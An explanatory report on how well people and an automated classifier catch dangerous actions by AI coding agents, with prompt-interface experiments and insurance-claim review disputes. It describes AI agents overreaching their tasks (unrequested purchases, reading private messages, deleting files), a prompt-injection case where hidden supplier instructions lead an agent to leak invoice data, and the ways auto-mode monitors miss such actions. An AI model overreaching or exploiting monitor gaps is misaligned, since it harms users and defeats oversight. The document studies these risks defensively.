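In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. It warned of approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention after many routine approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the rate was 97% by August and interpreted such a high rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people catch dangerous commands, as with the Spanish police officers who followed 95% of their system's recommendations. Suppose Claude Code proposes 10,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret, because the agent may have started proposing better commands.

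Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of plans. A plan describes what Claude Code intends to do, and users can ask for one before it changes anything. The contrast suggests that people read plans and think about them, but it doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger in them. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that users send a plan back by choosing "No, keep planning", so many of the 39% are probably requests for a different approach to a safe job.

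Users' settings are better evidence that the principle was often missing in practice. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. An inspector who checked only that the prompt worked as designed would have missed these settings.

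Wu and colleagues studied the same problem from outside the company by surveying 203 developers in August and September 2026. They asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The most common type was letting the agent use the internet or other connected services (36%), and the least common was letting it read passwords or other sensitive files (21%).

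Developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could be due to chance). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). That gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, and approving a harmless command without close review does no damage.

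There is also some evidence that reviewers' behaviour changes over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient about everything. But the study didn't measure the code's quality, so it can't rule out that the agents improved and reviewers were right to approve more of their code.

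### A dangerous command for each of 1,053 people

Anthropic measured how many dangerous commands people catch, using a test much like the inserted threats in baggage screening. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but they thought the study was about coding, not approvals.

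Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews proposed actions instead of the user.

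The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught 137 of the commands and both missed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
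| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand part of the table shows that if a person and the classifier had both reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they were a poor backup for the classifier.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether the vendor timed the swap at random. If the timing wasn't random, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

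Fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, though, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, failed to understand the command, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Showing fewer prompts might keep the catch rate closer to 17% than 5%, but on these figures it would not make people reliable.

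### Reasons for caution

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, since interruptions make an agent less useful. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which helps, but Anthropic designed the comparison. No independent team appears to have repeated the part of the test that involved people. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

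The testers probably had less at stake than programmers risking their own databases, which could make the 13.6% too low. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. It also isn't clear how skilled they were. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the chart caption that Willison quotes. Someone who doesn't write software for a living might not recognise the danger in a command that a developer would refuse.

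A more basic limitation is that the commands were "clearly dangerous", so they would look wrong to anyone who understood them, whatever the project. Many real mistakes are dangerous only because of what the user meant. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code on their own computer, and the agent may delete the team's shared copies too. Project owners are better placed than any classifier to spot these mistakes, but the test left them out.

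The test also left out harmless commands, and Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for either people or the classifier. The result therefore needs to be read alongside separate measurements of how often auto mode stops something harmless.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged how much harm each had done and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

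These are real projects with real consequences, which the August test lacked. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 1,000 sessions of each kind, with serious harm in 10 of each. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 of the others, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic would need to publish the rates for all sessions to rule out this explanation.

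### How often the automated check is wrong

In auto mode, simple actions such as reading files run without review, and the classifier checks those that could do more damage. According to Anthropic's March account, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but engineers removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. A quick check clears most actions, and a slower one reconsiders those that the quick check flags.

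On 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

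In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness by giving Claude Code tasks that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear. They judged 253 of its actions. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because some changes to project files never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

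| Test of auto mode | Kind of action | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Real actions beyond the user's wishes | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Unclear instructions | 81% | 31.9% of those checked |
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. They also tested an earlier version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project it protects, partly in response to simulated attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with another company's model as the classifier and found harm in 14.8% of tasks on one benchmark. The figure was 19.7% for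 the same agent model working in a different set-up without any approval step.

The results suggest that auto mode is good at stopping commands that are dangerous in almost any project, but much less dependable when the danger depends on what the user meant. Nobody has given people the tests with unclear instructions, so we can't say whether they would do better than auto mode. Programmers might well do better if they paused to think about their own request, but not if they clicked "approve" out of habit.

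False blocks matter less here than missed dangerous commands. In the invented example of 10,000 commands, 20 of them dangerous, Anthropic's two figures imply that the classifier would stop about 18 dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones, though the figures come from different tests. The classifier therefore adds more errors than it prevents. But the agent can usually find another way to do a harmless job, so a false block causes a short delay, while a missed command might destroy a month's work. If the rate of false blocks were anywhere near 31.9%, users would probably give up on auto mode and turn off the checks.

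### The change of default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through a cloud provider at first had to opt in.

Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan when a person works with Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The current edition of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), based on checks made on 12 November, gives the same default but notes that some sessions still start with manual approval, including those configured for US health-privacy law. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

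Claude Code now asks the user to decide mainly in three situations. The user or the organisation may have written a rule that certain actions always need a prompt. After the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code may ask for permission instead of looking for another way. And if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

Under manual approval, a dangerous command at least appeared on the screen before it ran. In auto mode, a command that the classifier wrongly allows runs unless one of the user's own rules catches it, so the person mostly decides about actions that the classifier has already stopped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An organisation that wants this review to happen needs to write it into its rules, because the recommendation alone doesn't trigger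 a prompt.

### Should automated checks replace routine approvals?

The case for replacing manual approval with the classifier is that manual approval was already failing. In the August test, the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and fatigue didn't affect it. People reviewing commands alongside the classifier would have caught only six more. People who know that a classifier has already checked a command might also pay less attention than these testers, who didn't have that reassurance.

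*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a more general argument, treating a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that each request uses up a little. Past a certain point, asking more often makes the system less safe because the reviewer starts approving everything, including dangerous commands. This conclusion comes from a mathematical model, not a study of people, but the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with it.

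Supporters can add that people can stop approving routine actions and still keep control. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than newer users did, but also interrupted the agent more often. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent and stepped in when necessary. Their most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), while only 34% mentioned a risky command. People seem more likely to notice that an agent is doing the wrong job than that it is about to do something dangerous. A classifier could therefore handle the dangerous commands while people concentrate on the direction of the work.

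Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people approve prompts without reading them, but they blame this approval fatigue on the design of the agents. An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can follow, yet leaves the user to judge each step as an expert would. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the needs of the person overseeing an agent as much weight as what the agent can do.

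Their central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", builds on an argument the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation. The better an automatic system works, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state. When it fails, they have to take over in a rare and difficult situation with skills they have hardly used. A programmer who has let an agent run for weeks may similarly have little idea what a blocked command was for.

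Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. If a developer trains the next version of an agent on users' approvals, the training favours smooth, simplified plans, because tired users approve plans that read smoothly. These plans are harder to scrutinise, so users approve even more. This happens whenever a company treats approval as proof that the work was good, even if nobody intends it. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

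Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies for both the developer and the organisation that uses the agent. A developer might group related actions so that a person can review them together. Before an important step, the agent might ask what evidence would change the user's mind, or have the user record a view before seeing its recommendation. An employer might schedule breaks, rotate staff, keep people practising without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume alone. Employers could also plant known errors to learn when someone's attention is slipping, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could turn such monitoring into surveillance.

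Mitchell and colleagues reply to several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They answer that tired people don't read explanations closely, and that no screen can make up for an exhausting shift. A third is that future AI will be so well aligned with people's wishes that it will need little oversight. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that existing laws and safety policies require oversight now.

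The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedies, which they did not test on people overseeing agents. Some of the evidence that AI weakens judgement comes from quite different tasks, such as writing essays, and the two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill. Recording an answer first did not help participants in the heart-sound study. A programmer who must answer a question before each important command might think harder, or might learn to type anything that dismisses it.

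The two positions partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits within which an agent may act alone, and automatic checks for things that don't need judgement, rather than having a person approve every command. Auto mode could supply part of both the limits and the checks. The positions differ on how an agent should keep the person involved the rest of the time. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In the survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and these are the cases in which Ji and colleagues found the classifier weakest. An agent that asked "Do you mean the team's copies as well?" would interrupt the user once, with a question only the user can answer.

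The evidence favours auto mode for a programmer who would otherwise click through every prompt. It is much weaker for someone who reads each command carefully, and Anthropic said in March that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for such a person. Nobody has yet measured how well people handle the few decisions that auto mode still leaves to them. They might look harder at a prompt because it is rare, or they might have lost track of the work and approve it to get the agent moving again. Anthropic could find out by repeating its test with people who have used auto mode on their own projects for a month. It would disable execution and place the dangerous command among the prompts they still see. The test should also include harmless commands that look alarming.

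## Changing the approval request: experiments with AI agents

Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands while using Claude Code's ordinary approval request, so a different request might have helped them. A company can change what the request shows, when the person decides, and how many requests each reviewer handles. Researchers ran experiments on the first two in 2026, but the evidence on reviewers' workload comes only from company records, surveys and news reports.

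### What the request shows

A command often gives little idea of what it will do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that mishandled files or had flaws that could cause them to do so.

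They judged that user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information (some reports had both problems). Clearer prompts could therefore have helped directly in only about one report in nine. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything, so clearer prompts might also help indirectly. The software around the agent, such as filters that check the wording of a command but not its effect, contributed to 218 reports. These figures don't measure how often such failures happen, since people post about lost files but not about requests they rightly refused.

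Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested what happens when people get more information (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, November 2026). In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

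The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave 20 of them each of four interfaces:

- **Short description:** a conventional prompt that briefly describes the action.
- **Exact action:** the same prompt with the precise details, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Log:** the exact action, the user's original instructions, and everything the agent has done so far, in time order.
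- **Linked summary:** the same facts as the log, arranged around a statement of what the action would do. In the invoice case, it says that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It highlights the steps that support this but does not say whether the action breaks the user's instructions.

Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total. The Brier score in the last column measures how well people's confidence matched their results. Lower is better, and someone who always said they were 50% sure would score 0.25.

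| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected | Median time | Workload score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
| Linked summary | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

Volunteers who saw more of the facts approved far fewer unsafe requests. The log added both the original instructions and the agent's history, so the experiment can't show which helped more. A company could test the instructions alone, which take up much less screen space.

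The evidence that arrangement matters is weaker. Volunteers with the linked summary approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than volunteers with the log, after adjustment for differences between tasks and people, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. Volunteers with the summary also decided about five seconds faster, with little difference in workload. When an unsafe request depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each interface, so one sentence may be too short to explain that many steps.

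However, people with the linked summary took twice as long as people with the short description and rejected more safe requests. This was still worthwhile in the experiment because half of the requests were unsafe. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe, switching from the short description to the linked summary would, at the experiment's rates, stop about 3 more unsafe actions and reject about 58 more safe ones. That may still be worthwhile if an unsafe action could expose a customer's data, but not if it would only create a file in the wrong folder. The rates would probably change too, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, as baggage officers do.

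Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. They also showed volunteers only correct summaries, but in real use a monitoring program has to work out which data went into which file, and it can make mistakes. In a separate test without people, their monitor identified 107 of 120 unsafe actions, missed seven, and reported too little information to judge the other six. A reviewer might trust a wrong summary more than no summary, so a company should include some wrong summaries in its own test. When the monitor also blocked actions itself, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104.

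### When the person decides

People can decide what an agent may do before it starts working. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval during the work, 14 let users write rules beforehand, and 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders. In principle, a person who writes a rule in advance can think about it calmly and doesn't have to answer the same question repeatedly.

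*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) compared three approaches in a preregistered experiment. The main analysis covers 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

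One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model screened the actions and let eight run automatically, leaving participants to decide on the other ten, which included all seven overreaching actions. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

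| | Prompt for every action | Automatic screening | Rules written beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when shown in a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people with a prompt for every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automatic screening, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all necessary actions.

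Assignment was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group. In the initial randomised sample of 94, people with rules blocked 25 points less overreach than people with prompts (9.8 to 40.2). This estimate is less precise because only 16 of them had rules, but it shows that the extra recruits did not create the effect.

Advance rules did worse because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to a prompt during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

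With rules, 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead, including those that the rules settled automatically, compared with 40% without rules. The gap comes from the prompts, where people with rules approved 66.8% of overreaching actions. If they had approved 40.3%, as people without rules did, about 39% of all overreaching actions would have gone ahead, so the rules themselves did little harm. Part of the higher approval rate may reflect who was left to answer, since cautious people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the 60% also counts the actions those people blocked.

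Yan's data can't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risk by writing a rule, or they may have seen "ask" as a sign that the action was acceptable in principle. A researcher could examine this by giving all participants the same prompts and having only half the participants write rules first.

The broad categories also made firm rules difficult to write. A participant who never allowed spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. Narrower rules, such as "allow payments for things I asked for, up to $50", might work better, although nobody tested them here. But many participants avoided a firm rule even where a broad one would have worked. Every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose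 "ask". Their choice was understandable because they didn't know what the assistant would try to do.

The screening group's results suggest that people may not look harder when prompts are rarer. Seven of the group's ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people who saw every action, but the group still approved slightly more overreach. Rules did not clearly save time. Participants with rules spent an average of 129 seconds on their rules and decisions, compared with 142 seconds for people who answered every prompt, but the difference could be due to chance. Over weeks of use, the time saved on prompts could well outweigh the time spent writing rules.

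Overreach is not always harmful. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the prompt group approved. But people with rules approved more often on each of the seven actions, including permanently deleting an old work timesheet (59% against 35%), so harmless requests alone don't explain the result. The day was also simulated, so nobody's own money or messages were at stake.

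A company can also postpone the decision until the work is finished. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. It requests approval during the work only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage. The changes in the other three stayed in the separate area for the user to judge, but the researchers did not test whether real users would spot them. A person who faces hundreds of changed files after a long job might accept them all.

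### Who reviews, and how much

Even a well-designed request only helps if someone has time to read it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work with software agents and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

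These answers are useful for designing a prompt. For example, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a prompt should make such actions easy to recognise. But the survey measured what people say they do, not how many unsafe requests they catch, and its sample was drawn partly from the researchers' contacts and social media.

Company records can show what reviewers do when their workload rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

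The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table shows these changes for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming the earlier shares applied then.

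| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but about nine times as many went through without human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

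The study provides little evidence about whether this was dangerous. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Nobody inserted known errors to see how many the reviewers caught. A silent approval may come from someone who read the code and found nothing wrong, and the AI reviewers may have caught faults that people used to catch.

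Less review may also reflect a few very active contributors rather than a general change in behaviour. In a sample of public AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed pull requests with signs of AI use less often than other pull requests, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. A company that finds such a gap should check whose changes are going unreviewed before it changes the prompt for everyone.

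Another option is to assign review to senior staff, and Amazon's reported use of it drew wide attention in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘Proceed with caution’* that, according to the Financial Times, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues after several failures of its shopping site. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

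Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior executive planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The phrase could mean many things besides senior sign-off. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, mentions the reported sign-off rule but not Amazon's denial, so it does not confirm the rule.

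Even if Amazon had introduced the rule, it would not be evidence that senior sign-off works, because nobody has published figures on failures before and after it. Senior engineers may recognise more errors, but there are few of them. If one senior engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing each change from five colleagues, who each produce 44 changes a month, the reviews take more than two and a half hours every working day, twice as long as at the earlier rate of 21 changes. A company that can't spare the time could reserve senior review for changes that would be hard to reverse or could take down a whole service.

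The Straits Times column also warns that a person with the final say may simply take the blame when a badly designed system fails. To avoid this, the company should give senior engineers fewer other duties and let them send back work they haven't had time to check.

### Testing a new prompt before using it

A company that plans to change its approval prompt should first compare the old and new versions on the same tasks. It can copy requests from its own records, remove private data, and ask people who know the projects to agree on which requests are safe. As with seeded errors, the unsafe requests should come from real mistakes where possible, and some of the safe ones should look alarming. Some unsafe requests should also look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier. Nothing that participants approve should actually run.

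The company then randomly assigns staff to one version and gives them their usual workload, with far more safe requests than unsafe ones. If it also plans to add rules or automatic screening, it should test these together with the approval request and count every unsafe action that goes ahead, whether a person approved it or a rule allowed it. Otherwise it could mistake fewer prompts for an improvement in safety.

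The test needs to measure the detection rate, the false rejection rate and how long people take. Managers should decide in advance how many extra false rejections they would accept for each additional unsafe action stopped. Suppose the company handles 20,000 requests a month, 20 of them unsafe, and the test gives these invented results.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests caught | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
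| Safe requests rejected | 1% (about 200) | 3% (about 600) |

With the new prompt, people would stop five more unsafe actions a month and reject about 400 more safe requests. If each needless rejection wastes two minutes, the company would lose about 13 hours of work a month. That loss is worth accepting if one of the five actions would have deleted a customer database.

The test also has to be large enough to detect a useful difference. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per interface, so their comparison of the log with the linked summary was uncertain by about 12 points either way. A company would need roughly 80 people per version to halve that uncertainty. A smaller company could have each person use both versions on different sets of requests, with half of the staff starting on the new one. It should repeat the test after a month of normal use, because staff may read a new prompt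 carefully only while it is unfamiliar.

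## Insurance claims: reviewers' time, targets and authority

A clearer approval request helps only if the reviewer has time to read it and is free to say no without penalty. Two disputes in American health insurance are mainly about whether reviewers had that time or freedom.

US insurers can refuse to pay for care they judge not "medically necessary". In many states a doctor employed by the insurer, usually called a medical director, must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect that doctor to look at the patient's records and use medical judgement.

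### What Cigna's doctors signed

Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, checks some claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is on Cigna's approved list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, and what happens next is disputed.

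In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal records and interviews with former staff, that medical directors signed denials in batches without opening patient files. According to the records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes each, the same denials would have taken 20,000 hours, which is about 60 doctors working full time over the two months.

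One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. The test had found a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Cigna (2023) called the reporting inaccurate and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna says the system covers about 50 tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and uses no algorithms or AI. It says medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match, that they have no incentive to deny, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. The review happens after patients have received the treatment, so Cigna says the process denies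 nobody care.

Both accounts of the numbers could be right. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, it would have checked about 5 million in those two months. But the other 94% were claims that no doctor needed to see, so that figure can't show how carefully doctors reviewed the rest. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor who signs a list of mismatched codes has the same task as one who signs a list from a neural network.

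Careful review of small claims is unlikely because it can cost more than it saves. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to its denial list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Having a doctor read each file properly could have cost more than that. An insurer in that position could keep paying the small claims, or pay for the reading and accept the loss. If doctors sign denials without reading the files, the insurer saves money but patients are misled about who decided.

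### Predicting how long a patient needs care

The second dispute concerns older people who need rehabilitation after a hospital stay, often in a nursing home. Many have a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the public programme for older Americans. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for several insurers. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

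Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained the records of a patient named Walter. Two days before her plan stopped paying, a naviHealth medical director cited the tool's estimate of 16.6 days in arguing that she no longer qualified. STAT's summary of the series, on the Online Journalism Awards site, describes an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Employees told the reporters that they could be fired for straying from the tool's predictions.

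UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the tool was only a guide. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, says in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that they follow Medicare's criteria. It says care staff use the tool to suggest what support a patient will need and to help families plan.

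Even if a medical director makes every final decision, the director may have little room to disagree when the people preparing the cases must keep total stays within 1% of the prediction. Suppose a care manager has 20 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days. The predicted total is 340 days, so the target allows 3.4 extra days. If one patient needs five more days, the manager misses the target unless others leave earlier than predicted. This gives the manager a reason to refuse the extra days that is unrelated to the patient's needs.

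The target would also make the tool look accurate. If staff end stays when the tool predicts, actual stays will match the predictions even if patients needed to stay longer. The company would have to check how patients did afterwards, for example how many went back to hospital.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's policies promised a decision by a medical director, but that medical directors were not really involved. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects Cigna's reading of its own policy, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It adds that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a claim allegedly cannot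 even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. Three of the six plaintiffs lost the parts of their case that depended on PxDx, because Cigna gave evidence that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims and they offered none in reply. Courthouse News reports that the judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

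In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an algorithm. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

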